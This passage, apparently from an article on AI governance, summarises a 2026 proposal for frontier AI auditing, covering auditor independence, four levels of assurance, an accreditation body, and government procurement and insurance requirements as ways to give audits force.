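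OpenAI also chose the assessors and negotiated their terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would depend less on such arrangements. Auditors would use governance records and staff interviews to examine how a company makes safety decisions, as well as how its models behave. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The full findings would go to executives, the board and sometimes regulators, and the public would get a shorter version. An oversight body could withdraw auditors' accreditation, and would be modelled on the one that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

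Several of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and more auditing would mean more work for them. The proposal does address the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own auditor, and calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second, which they propose as the near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more access to internal information and a view of the whole company. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the technology and organisation needed for the top two levels do not exist yet. An auditor today could therefore check that the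 entries in a log are accurate, but could not guarantee that the log is complete.

An audit also needs someone to act on it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits before buying AI systems for sensitive uses such as defence and health, and set what insurers must cover. A developer would then need an auditor's report to get a large government contract, much as researchers needed a registration number to publish in a leading journal. The buyer could also ask for the auditor's opinion on the decision log, and refuse to sign until the developer had explained each missing test.
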